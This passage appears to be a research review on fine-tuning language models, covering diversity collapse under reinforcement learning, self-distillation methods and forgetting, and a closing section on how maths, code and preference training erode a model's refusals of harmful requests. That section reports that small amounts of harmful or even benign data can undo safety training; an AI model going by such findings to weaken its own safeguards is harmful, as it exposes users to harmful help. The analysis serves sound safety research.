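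SFT on a stronger model's reasoning had the opposite effect. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its starting model at every k. The training widened the range of problems the model could solve, even though copying another model's answers tends to cause the most forgetting elsewhere. Presumably this happened because R1 supplied solutions that the Qwen model rarely or never produced.

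Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning gives models no new ways to reason. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) partly supports this. Of 29 maths problems that a small model got right only after training, the starting model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. But it solved them 23.5% of the time on average, so they were never far beyond its ability. The paper also reports that 2,000 more training steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%.

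*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind *Retaining by Doing*) gives the strongest reply. It argues that a model may gain new abilities even as its pass@256 falls, because most updates go to problems that can no longer raise that score. If one in eight sampled answers to a problem is right, the estimated success rate is 1/8 and pass@256 is already almost exactly 100%, so more training on that problem can only narrow the model further.

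When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained for 20 epochs, its average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7% between epochs 5 and 20, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model had failed on all 256 attempts, but there were more problems that the starting model had solved and the trained model failed on every attempt. Luck could account for some of these changes, since a model with a 0.3% success rate on a problem has a 46% chance of failing it 256 times in a row.

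Another of their experiments is harder to explain by luck. They updated the model only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong, so training could only make wrong answers less likely. Pass@256 rose above the starting model's on both hard benchmarks. When they updated only on problems the model already solved, pass@256 fell, and it fell further the more reliably the model had solved them.

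This led to a gated method that gives most weight to unsolved problems and skips those the model has already solved several times in eight attempts. The table shows pass@1, then pass@256. The gated method builds on the one in the second row, a version of REINFORCE that gives right answers less weight than wrong ones.

| Training | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 |
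| Reweighted REINFORCE, 20 epochs | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 |
| The same, stopped after 5 epochs | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 |
| Skipping solved problems | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 |

Skipping solved problems restored the lost variety but lowered the score on a single attempt by one or two points. Stopping training early restored part of the variety and lowered that score slightly more, but it needs no new method.

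Other training runs have avoided the decline. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a trillion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off while pass@1 kept climbing. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, but the models also had a teacher's guidance on problems near or beyond their limits, so the gain doesn't come from reinforcement learning alone. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes two simpler approaches from earlier work, training for thousands of steps and sampling more answers per prompt, though pass@k improved only slightly when Yue and colleagues increased the samples from 8 to 32.

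### Variety after imitation and preference training

SFT narrows a model for a different reason: each training step lowers the score of every token except the one in the training answer. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows this for a single token. If the model gives four possible tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the training answer uses the third, one step changes their scores in proportion to −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1. This includes sensible alternatives, so training on "I like coffee" also makes "I like tea" less likely. Further training lowers the alternatives until their probabilities are almost zero. SFT would learn a mixture of answers if the data had many for each prompt, but most datasets have only one.

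GEM mainly lowers the probabilities of the most likely alternatives to the training token, and lowers them less once the training token is much more likely than they are. In theory, the trained model ends up with a flattened version of the data's distribution, with each probability raised to the power β and then rescaled. At β = 0.7, the value used in the GEM paper, a 90–10 split in the data would become 82–18 in the model.

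After three epochs of training on general instructions, Llama-3.1-8B had an output entropy of 0.42 with ordinary SFT and 0.76 with GEM. The two models wrote a correct program on the first attempt about equally often (32.7% and 32.6%), but given 100 attempts, the GEM model solved 82.5% of the problems and the SFT model 75.5%. Thede and colleagues found that SFT also makes answer lengths more uniform, which is another sign of lost variety.

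The loss can build up when a model trains repeatedly on its own output. Suppose a question has two right answers, and each generation of the model gives them in exactly the same proportions as n samples from the previous generation. The chance that two of the model's answers differ is then multiplied, on average, by 1 − 1/n each generation. With five samples per generation and an even start, that chance falls on average from 50% to 13% after six generations, even though nothing favours either answer.

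*No Model Required* (2026) measured something similar over six generations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In each generation the model wrote 80 documents and trained on 40 of them. Without filtering, its text carried 0.79 bits per word by the end. Choosing the 40 documents with the highest entropy under the model's own token probabilities raised this to 1.16, and choosing the 40 least repetitive ones raised it to 1.43. The last filter selects for the same quantity that the test measures, which inflates its result, but this doesn't affect the comparison between 0.79 and 1.16.

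*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), is the broadest comparison of preference methods. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and tested them on both Reddit posts and news articles. To measure diversity, they sampled 16 summaries per text from Llama-3.1-8B and scored how much the meanings differed, with 0 meaning identical. SFT on the Reddit data kept the most variety. DPO scored 0.23 and ORPO, a preference method without a reference model, scored 0.32. PPO and GRPO scored about 0.10 higher than these two.

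Of the two methods, reinforcement learning narrowed the model's answers less in these runs. This doesn't contradict the maths results, because these runs lasted one epoch and used a KL penalty and a learned reward, whereas the maths runs made many passes over problems with a single right answer.

The GRPO model's answers were more varied, and its performance dropped less on unfamiliar texts. A language model judged its summaries better than human-written ones for 62.6% of Reddit posts, which were familiar, and 58.8% of news articles, which were not. The DPO model's rate fell from 89.9% to 58.1%, so its large advantage on Reddit posts disappeared on news articles.

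The source of the training answers affected variety more than the training method did. When a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the preferred news summaries, the diversity score after offline training, such as DPO, fell to 0.06 or 0.07. The models trained this way also had some of the highest win rates on news, 83.4% for SFT and 78.5% for DPO. Karouzos and colleagues consider consistency desirable in news summaries, so near-identical ones may be fine there, but the same training would be a poor choice for a creative writing assistant.

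### Remedies during reinforcement learning

Cui and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, rewarding entropy directly, with bonuses of four sizes. The two smallest had little effect, the largest made entropy grow out of control, and the other held entropy steady but didn't improve accuracy. A penalty for moving away from the starting model also steadied entropy, but it lowered accuracy. Yue and colleagues found that a very small penalty of this kind left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much worse. This is surprising, because the penalty keeps the model close to a more varied one.

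Changing the clipping is more promising, because GRPO's usual limits keep rare tokens from becoming much more likely. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. A variant called clip-higher raises the upper limit to 28%. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* found that loosening the lower limit instead makes the collapse worse.

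Cui and colleagues instead target the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance. In the first training step of one model, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Their Clip-Cov method leaves a random selection of high-covariance tokens out of the update, while KL-Cov penalises changes to the highest ones. These are average scores on seven maths benchmarks:

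| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| Clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

Clip-higher became unstable later in training and lowered the larger model's MATH-500 score from 84.2 to 77.2. KL-Cov caused no such drop for that model on any of the seven benchmarks. All seven are maths tests, so the comparison does not measure what the models forgot.

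High entropy isn't useful in itself. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical notes on reinforcement learning, describes a run without Clip-Cov in which entropy stayed high but accuracy fluctuated. In other runs, low entropy accompanied real improvement. Clip-Cov also failed to prevent one later collapse in answer length.

### Is lost variety a cause of forgetting?

Entropy can collapse on the training prompts without much damage to general knowledge, and knowledge can decline without a collapse on general prompts. GRPO can bring entropy on the training problems close to zero, yet in most experiments it barely lowers scores on other tasks. SFT lowers those scores much more, but Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *Entropic Control for Homeostatic Optimization* that it raised entropy on general instructions, meaning their model became less certain about material outside the new task.

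Wu and colleagues suggest that a change in entropy in either direction is a warning sign. They compared 32 training configurations of a small Qwen model and measured how much entropy on general data had changed after 20 steps. Configurations with larger changes tended to score lower on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, at step 150. The correlation was −0.62, which would account for 38% of the variation. However, the configurations differed in learning rate and in how much general data they included, and either could affect both entropy and forgetting. The p-value of 0.014 also looks odd, because a correlation this strong would give about that value with 15 runs and a far smaller one with 32.

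The method replays general data and gives it more weight when entropy drifts. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, MMLU fell from 55.2 to 48.9 after ordinary SFT and to 51.5 with the method. A direct KL penalty kept it at 54.5, but the model learned less maths (55.3% against 59.3%). The method's benefit may come from the additional replay rather than tracking entropy, since raising the fixed replay weight also improved MMLU, up to a certain weight.

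GEM gives more direct support. Scores on six general benchmarks fell by 1.5 points on average after ordinary SFT and by 0.3 after GEM. The difference is small, and GEM also changed the weights less, which could explain both the variety and the better retention. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) reduced forgetting by giving less weight to training tokens where the model was confident, meaning its predictions had low entropy. It attributes the forgetting mostly to tokens that contradict a confident prediction. This method uses low entropy to identify what to protect, which is different from keeping entropy high.

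In *Learning without Overwriting*, Uemura and Suzuki (2026) describe one way that losing variety could cause forgetting. They treat reasoning as a path through a graph, where many steps have several equally good continuations. SFT on one correct path changes the model's choice at every step, including steps where the choice didn't matter for the new task but did for an old one. They prove that this can make the model forget the old task. Their proof assumes that tasks conflict only at steps where the new task doesn't depend on the choice, so it shows that such forgetting is possible but not that it is common.

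The better-supported harm of losing variety is that the model learns less from later training. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on competition maths and then on AppWorld, where an agent carries out tasks in simulated apps, or in the reverse order. Models first trained with GRPO did poorly in the second stage because they no longer explored, while models trained with methods that preserve entropy kept exploring and learned more.

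Losing variety is most like forgetting when the lost behaviour is rare. A solution that appears once in 200 attempts contributes almost nothing to average accuracy, so a model can lose it while its score rises. The same would be true of behaviours that pass@k doesn't count. If a model points out a hidden ambiguity in 2% of its answers, losing that behaviour lowers the rate by only two percentage points. A tester would need about 150 samples from the starting model to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. Most of the benchmarks used to measure forgetting take one answer per question.

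## Learning from a prompted copy of the same model

Reinforcement learning needs a reward to train on fresh answers, while self-distillation can train on them using demonstrations or feedback. A copy of the model gets extra information in its prompt, such as a worked solution, and the model learns to match the copy's token probabilities without seeing it. If fresh answers are enough to prevent forgetting, self-distillation on them should cause about as little forgetting as reinforcement learning does.

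### One loss, two sources of answers

Call the copy with extra information c in its prompt the teacher, π_T, and the model in training the student, π. In on-policy self-distillation, the student writes the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{on}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\sum_t D\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<t}),\;\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

In off-policy self-distillation, the teacher writes it:

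$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{off}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,c)}\Big[\sum_t D\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<t}),\;\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

D measures how much the two next-token distributions differ. It can be KL in either direction or a symmetric mixture of both. If D is KL(π_T‖π), the off-policy loss has the same average gradient as SFT on the teacher's answers.

In the train question, the teacher's prompt would include the correct answer A as an example. The student, which sees only the question, writes "60 ÷ 45 = 1.33, so 1.33 km/h". Suppose the student gives "45" a probability of 60% and "0.75" 40% after "60 ÷", while the teacher gives them 10% and 90%. With D as KL(π‖π_T), each token's advantage is the log of the teacher's probability divided by the student's, which is −1.79 for "45" and +0.81 for "0.75", so the student learns to divide by 0.75. GRPO would instead give every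 token of the wrong answer the same negative advantage, including the harmless "60 ÷".

After "60 ÷ 45 =", both models almost certainly continue with "1.33", so the student learns very little from the rest of the line. In the off-policy version, the teacher would probably have written "60 ÷ 0.75 = 80", so the student would have trained on an entirely correct line.

Self-distillation therefore copies a target, as imitation training does, but also lowers the probability of particular tokens, as contrastive training does. The teacher's weights can stay fixed at the starting model's or slowly follow the student's through a moving average. If the student is stationary, a teacher that moves 1% of the remaining distance at each step covers about 10% of the original distance in 10 steps, and one that moves 5% covers about 40%.

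### Learning from demonstrations and from feedback

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) tested the on-policy version with demonstrations, called self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each of three tasks separately. Each cell shows the model's accuracy on the new task, then its average on six general benchmarks.

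| Training | Chemistry | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| SFT | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| SFT, then a recovery stage | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
| SDFT | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

The recovery stage is the Thinking Machines method, in which the starting model scores the trained model's answers to general prompts. Models trained with SDFT learned more than those trained with SFT in every case, and lost at most one point on average across the general benchmarks. One individual loss was larger. Training on chemistry with SDFT lowered the IFEval score from 74.3 to 66.8, while SFT lowered it to 35.3.

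When one model learned all three tasks in turn, it kept its earlier skills with SDFT but lost them with SFT. SDFT also raised pass@k for every k tested, up to 128, so the gains didn't come from narrowing the model to its most common answers.

The teacher was accurate and close to the starting model. On the tool-use task, the teacher solved all the examples, while the starting model solved 42%. The teacher's KL divergence from the starting model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for the SFT model. These distances are more useful as a comparison than as absolute values. A model that is always right should have a KL divergence of at least −ln 0.42, or about 0.87, from one that is right 42% of the time. The teacher's 0.68 is below that minimum, so the figures may be averages per token, or the accuracies may differ when answers are sampled.

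The comparison with SFT may overstate how much SFT forgets. Shenfeld and colleagues tried the same learning rates for both methods but chose settings only by performance on the new task, and *Tune for Retention* found that this can select SFT runs that forget much more than necessary. Shenfeld and colleagues also compared SDFT with two ways of training on the teacher's own answers. SDFT did better, but they measured only accuracy on tool use, so the experiment doesn't show whether fresh answers reduced forgetting.

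SDFT can also preserve a model's extended reasoning when the demonstrations contain no reasoning. Before fine-tuning, Olmo-3-7B-Think scored 31.2% on the medical questions, with responses averaging 4,612 tokens. SFT on short answers lowered the score to 23.5% and the average length to 3,273 tokens. SDFT on the same data raised the score to 43.7%, with responses averaging 4,180 tokens.

The method needs a model that can make good use of an example in its prompt. SDFT did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model but seven points better with a 14-billion-parameter one. It also worked poorly for turning a model that doesn't reason at length into one that does.

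Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, replaced the demonstration with feedback on the student's own attempt, a method they call self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO). In their example, Qwen3-8B writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." With that feedback in its prompt, the teacher gives a lower probability to the code that includes n, and roughly the same probability as before to the rest. No one has to supply a corrected program. The feedback can also be an error message, or a correct answer from another of the student's attempts.

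Training Qwen3-8B on 131 recent competition programming problems raised its score from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO. Training used half of the unit tests, and the final score used all of them. The model's average on held-out tests of instruction-following, writing and knowledge fell from 43.5 to 42.4 with SDPO and to 41.8 with GRPO.

A difference of 0.6 points is too small to establish that SDPO forgets less, but SDPO learned considerably more while forgetting a similar amount. SFT on the teacher's correct answers forgot only 0.4 points more than reinforcement learning did, with a held-out average of 41.4. Those answers were stale, but they came from a model closely related to the student.

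### When SDPO forgot more than GRPO

Wang and colleagues set a harder test of retention. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on maths, science, tool use and coding, in that order, with a correct solution in the SDPO teacher's prompt. These are averages over ten tests, two for each of the four subjects and one each for logic and general knowledge:

| After training on | GRPO | SDPO, fixed teacher | SDPO, teacher moving 5% per step |
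|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.6 | 61.6 | 61.6 |
| Maths | 64.5 | 64.3 | 60.6 |
| Science | 66.9 | 67.0 | 55.3 |
| Tool use | 69.1 | 59.0 | 0.1 |
| Coding | 69.9 | 52.6 | 0.0 |

With a fixed teacher, SDPO kept up with GRPO for two tasks and then fell behind. Its final average was below the starting model's, but without the two tool-use tests it would have been 1.7 points above. On the main tool-use test, the score fell from 48.5% to 37.4% while the model was training on tool use, which is a failure to learn rather than forgetting. The score then fell to 9.9% during the coding stage.

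There was also a lot of ordinary forgetting. The score on competition maths rose from 32.7% to 56.4% after the first stage, then fell to 34.4% by the end. The GPQA score fell from 62.9% to 51.8%. The model trained with GRPO ended with higher scores than the starting model on all ten tests.

However, SDPO used a learning rate ten times higher than GRPO's and trained on four times as many questions per step, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. Wang and colleagues, who took the learning rates from Hübotter and colleagues, also found that SDPO changed the weights and the answers more than GRPO did. They attribute this to SDPO's denser signal, but the higher learning rate could have the same effect.

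One of their remedies helps separate the explanations. After the maths stage, they averaged SDPO's weights with the starting model's, which halves the change that training made. The competition maths score fell from 56.4% to 51.7%, still well above GRPO's 44.7%. The GPQA score recovered from 58.7% to 62.3%, almost level with GRPO's 62.8%, but the logic puzzle score rose only from 74.5% to 76.4%, well below GRPO's 80.8%. Much of the forgetting in science therefore looks like the result of changing the weights too much, while the loss in logic needs further explanation.

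The settings also worked very badly for SFT. In a three-task sequence with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the final average was 71.8 for GRPO, 11.6 for SDPO and zero for SFT. A model that scores zero on every test has probably stopped giving usable answers, so these runs are little evidence of how much forgetting is unavoidable with SFT or SDPO.

The collapse with the fast-moving teacher has a clearer cause. The maths and science prompts required the final answer in a box, while the tool-use prompts required a different format. By the third stage, the model was endlessly repeating the command for a box. Wang and colleagues suggest a feedback loop: the student overuses the command, the overuse passes to the teacher through its weights, and the next update strengthens it in the student. Hübotter and colleagues also saw training diverge when the teacher was simply the current student with feedback in its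 prompt. That setup scored at most 36.1%, compared with 48.8% for a fixed teacher and 49.3% for one moving 1% per step.

### Letting the teacher write some of the tokens

In the train example, once the student has written "60 ÷ 45 =", the teacher has little left to correct, so fresh answers can be poor material for teaching. *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) measured this on chemistry questions. The difference between teacher and student was 3.3 times as large in the first quarter of a student-written answer as in the last.

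In *Adaptive Supervised Anchoring for On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) report a more dramatic version. With the solution in its prompt, a Qwen3-4B teacher predicted the next token of that solution 80.4% of the time when continuing the solution itself, but only 6.5% when continuing the student's attempt. The second figure probably exaggerates the problem because tokens are compared position by position. If the student adds one extra word at the start, sensible guidance can count as wrong. Yang and colleagues add a separate SFT loss on the correct solution, which is strongest when the student's attempts are least like that solution.

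Talaei and colleagues instead let the student write until the two models' next-token distributions differ by more than a threshold, at which point the teacher writes that one token. In the train example, the teacher would write "0.75" and the student would finish the calculation. The loss still covers every token. A threshold near zero gives off-policy training, and a very high one gives on-policy training.

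They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same chemistry collection as Shenfeld and colleagues, and used the same six general benchmarks:

| Who wrote the answers | Chemistry | Average change on general benchmarks | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 34.2 | none | 72.9 |
| Teacher | 65.0 | −6.64 | 47.0 |
| Student | 71.0 | −4.47 | 49.5 |
| Student, with the teacher taking over at times | 73.5 | −1.38 | 66.8 |

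Matching the teacher's full distributions on its answers gave nearly the same loss (−6.65) as SFT on those answers. Fresh answers reduced forgetting by about two points, and the mixture reduced it by another three, even though the student wrote less of the text. Less training alone doesn't explain the mixture's result, because it used 2.20 million tokens, fewer than on-policy training but more than the 1.82 million in the off-policy runs that forgot most.

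Over 90% of the mixture's advantage over on-policy training comes from IFEval, so this is mainly a result about following formatting instructions. It also depends on the set-up. With on-policy self-distillation, the same model lost 4.5 points here but only 1.0 in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment. That 3.5-point difference is larger than the gap between on-policy training and the mixture. One difference between the set-ups is that Talaei and colleagues describe a fixed teacher, while the SDFT teacher was updated to follow the student. With a newer model, Qwen3-4B, all the methods stayed close to the starting model and hardly differed.

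### A theory of sparse hints

Uemura and Suzuki prove that self-distillation can completely avoid forgetting under certain assumptions. In their graph model, the states of a solution form clusters. Moves within a cluster are easy, like rearranging an equation, and moves between clusters are the essential steps. A task is solved when the path through these states reaches the right final cluster.

The first assumption is that related tasks conflict only over easy moves, never over essential steps. The second is that the starting model already handles the easy moves well, reaches every useful exit from a cluster reasonably often, and takes each essential step with a small but nonzero probability.

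The teacher's hint lists only the essential steps of one correct path. At a state mentioned in the hint, the teacher multiplies the probability of every other move by a small number ε and then rescales. If the student takes the right step 20% of the time and ε is 0.01, the teacher takes it

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.8\times 0.01}\approx 96\%$$

of the time. At all other states, the teacher and student have identical probabilities, so the loss and its gradient are zero there. Later tasks then leave the easy moves alone and can only strengthen the essential steps that tasks share. The theorem says that, with high probability, an old task's success rate stays above the bound it had reached after its own training, however long training on later tasks continues.

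SFT also trains the easy moves, so it has no such protection. Suppose an old task has ten equally likely correct paths and eight of them conflict with the new task. As SFT continues, the probability of those eight approaches zero, and success on the old task falls to at most 20%. But in this model, SFT can correct the starting model's mistakes on easy moves, which self-distillation leaves in place.

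The proof assumes that the teacher changes only the essential steps. A real demonstration also has its own wording, layout and length, any of which can shift the teacher's probabilities throughout an answer. When Uemura and Suzuki tested Qwen3-1.7B on algebra followed by probability, self-distillation preserved the algebra while SFT didn't. But they built the teacher to change only one faulty step at a time and capped its KL from the unprompted version at 0.1. The experiment supports sparse updates as a way to avoid forgetting, but it doesn't show that SDFT or SDPO makes sparse updates.

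### Dense signals and distant teachers

Wang and colleagues conclude that a dense signal can do harm, and some of their experiments suggest this. With the fast-moving teacher, leaving a randomly chosen quarter of the tokens out of the loss raised the average after the third task from 0.1 to 1.9. Leaving out three quarters raised it to 23.5, still far below the starting model's 61.6. With the fixed teacher, applying the loss to the model's reasoning as well as its final answer lowered the average after all four tasks from 52.6 to 42.8.

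Density can't be the whole explanation, because all of Talaei and colleagues' methods apply the training loss to every token, yet they lose anywhere from 1.4 to 6.6 points. A token on which teacher and student agree adds nothing to the loss. Density amplifies any differences between them, useful or not, which is a good reason to use a lower learning rate with SDPO than with GRPO.

The student learns to match the teacher, whatever the source of the answers on which the two are compared. In Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's two-peaked model, the demonstration changes how the teacher's probability is split between old and new behaviour. Suppose it halves the odds of the old behaviour. A student that matches a fixed teacher ends up at half its original odds and stays there. But if the teacher repeatedly takes on the student's weights and the demonstration halves the odds each time, they fall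 to a quarter, then an eighth, even when the answers are fresh.

But a moving teacher can sometimes do better than a fixed one. Wang and colleagues replaced the teacher with the current student every 10 steps and held it fixed in between. After maths training, the student averaged 72.9 on five tests, compared with 71.9 for a teacher that never changed and 65.3 for one that moved 5% at every step. The student seems to benefit from an up-to-date teacher as long as the teacher stays fixed for a while between updates.

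Keeping the teacher close to the student also has a drawback. When Hübotter and colleagues added the student's failed attempt to the teacher's prompt, the teacher stayed nearer to that attempt and got the same test output as before 30% of the time, up from 10%. The student trained this way reached 44.5% instead of 48.3%, and its entropy fell from 0.38 to 0.23. *iSDFT* (2026) treats this distance as adjustable. It describes ordinary SDFT as one extreme, in which the student is trained to match the teacher completely rather than to use it as an indication of which way to move.

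The most important condition is probably that the teacher differs from the student only where the task requires it. Shenfeld and colleagues noticed that students began answers with "Based on the text..." when they had no text, because they had copied the phrase from a teacher that did. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss fixed that problem. A developer can look for other patterns the student might copy before training by comparing the starting model's answers with and without the extra information in the prompt.

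## Refusals after narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model more willing to comply with harmful requests. *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) reported that a small number of harmful examples was enough to undo a chat model's safety training, and that ordinary instruction data also weakened it, though less. The models it tested are now old, and it used only supervised fine-tuning. More recent studies have looked at whether reinforcement learning and preference training do the same damage.

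### Reinforcement learning on maths and code

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) report the most optimistic results in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*. They compared eight models with their starting models. Six had been trained with verifiable rewards on maths or coding, and two with SFT on maths. The prompts came from four small collections, on hate speech, controversial topics, physical safety and harmful questions, and from a sample of 1,000 harmful prompts in the BeaverTails dataset. One classifier judged whether each answer was harmful, and another scored its harmfulness from 0 to 4.

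On average, the share of harmful answers rose by 24.75 percentage points after SFT and fell by 3.2 points after reinforcement learning. The harmfulness score rose by 0.83 after SFT and barely changed after reinforcement learning.

These averages combine very different starting models. The table shows the share of harmful answers for each model, weighting the five test sets by their number of prompts:

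| Starting model | Training | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | REINFORCE++, maths | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO, maths | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO, maths | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO, coding | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO, maths | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | GRPO, maths | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
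| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% |

Only the two runs that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made a model safer, and that model rarely refused before training. The other four reinforcement learning runs increased the share of harmful answers by 0.6 to 4.0 points. The largest of these increases is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 32-billion-parameter model's harmful answers on BeaverTails rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, about four standard errors. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have made the models that already refused slightly less safe.

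The last three rows give the fairest comparison, because those models share a starting point. SFT did much more damage there, but the loss function wasn't the only difference. Other groups had trained and released both SFT models, using different problems and reasoning written by other models. Cho and colleagues trained their own reinforcement learning models and stopped early. They report that this training maintained or modestly improved reasoning, so the reinforcement learning models may also have learned less. The two SFT models differ by 19 points, more than the 11-point gap between OpenThinker and the reinforcement learning model, so the choice of data and settings can evidently matter as much as the choice of method.

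The comparison by Chen and colleagues was better controlled, and it averages score changes over five tests, two of which are safety benchmarks (WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest). When GRPO trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general knowledge, the average improved slightly, so safety could have fallen a lot only if other scores rose enough to offset it. After GRPO on instruction-following, the same model's average fell 3.4 points, which could mean a fall of 8.5 points on both safety tests and no change on the other three. The average drops after SFT were much larger, but they also don't show how much of the loss was in safety.

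### What the safety-drift bound covers

Cho and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why verifiable rewards might preserve safety. They assume that each answer follows one of a limited number of paths, meaning patterns of reasoning. For a given prompt, path r has a fixed chance of success g(r) and a fixed chance of being safe s(r). Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β ideally multiplies the probability of each path by a weight w and then rescales:

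$$\pi^*(r)=\frac{\pi_0(r)\,w(r)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w]},\qquad w(r)=e^{\,g(r)/\beta}$$

The change in safety then depends on whether the paths that succeed also tend to be the safe ones:

$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[s]\Big|\;\le\;\frac{\big|\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(s,w)\big|}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w]}$$

At the exact optimum, the two sides are equal. Suppose β is 0.5, so a successful path has a weight of e², or 7.39, and a failed one has a weight of 1:

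| Path | Probability before | Weight | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds safely | 0.30 | 7.39 | 0.62 |
| Succeeds unsafely | 0.10 | 7.39 | 0.21 |
| Fails safely | 0.60 | 1 | 0.17 |

The probability of a safe answer falls from 0.90 to 0.79 because all the unsafe paths in this example succeed. If 90% of the successful paths and 90% of the failed ones had been safe, safety and success would be independent, so their covariance would be zero and the probability would stay at 0.90.

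The KL penalty offers little protection. Cho and colleagues list a β of 0.001 for their 32-billion-parameter model and 0.0001 for the 7-billion-parameter ones. At values this small, the ideal model drops failed paths almost completely, so safety in the example falls to 0.75, the share of successful paths that are safe.

They also prove a worst-case bound equal to the square root of the χ² divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. For a model that goes from succeeding with probability p to always succeeding, this bound is at least √(1/p − 1). If the starting model succeeds half the time or less, the bound is at least 1, which rules out nothing because a probability can't change by more than 1.

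A more basic limitation is that the formula applies to one prompt at a time. On a maths problem, almost every path is safe, so the covariance is close to zero. On a harmful request, the maths reward gives no path an advantage, so all the weights are equal. The theory therefore predicts almost no change on either kind of prompt. It leaves out the parameters shared between prompts, through which maths training presumably caused the four-point rise in the 32-billion-parameter model's harmful answers.

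### When arithmetic training erodes refusals

*Similar Models Learn Differently* found larger losses under verifiable rewards. Its main experiments used a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, which refused nearly 90% of harmful requests after SFT. The refusal rate of one version of this model fell by 18.2 points after GRPO training on Countdown and by 16.9 points after training on greatest common divisors. Both runs used a KL penalty, and neither reward was related to safety.

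One possible reason these losses are so much larger than those in Cho and colleagues' comparison is that the small model had much more to learn. Its accuracy on greatest common divisors rose from near zero to 59%, while the Qwen models could already solve many of their maths problems and so didn't have to change as much.

The small model was also pretrained on only about 49 billion tokens, which may have made its refusals less robust. Results with DPO support this. On XSTest, one of the three sets of harmful requests, DPO lowered the model's refusal rate by 51.9 percentage points. A version pretrained on 4 trillion tokens still refused 84.7% of those requests after the same DPO, so its rate fell by at most 15.3 points. Experiments on lightly pretrained models may therefore exaggerate the danger to deployed models.

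The two studies also measured different things. Cho and colleagues counted harmful answers, while *Similar Models Learn Differently* counted refusals, using a list of ten phrases such as "I cannot". The phrase list agreed with a trained refusal classifier on 97% to 99% of answers, so it detects refusals well. But a model can fail to refuse and still give no harmful help, especially if it has only a billion parameters.

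### Refusals after preference training

DPO damaged the same small model more than GRPO did. After training on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers rated by AI systems, the model's refusal rate fell by 32.2 points. It fell by 9.1 points after training on pairs based on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. The UltraFeedback run had 469 training steps and the Chatbot Arena run had about 160, so the difference doesn't show that human preferences are safer. The refusal rate also fell less with a lower learning rate.

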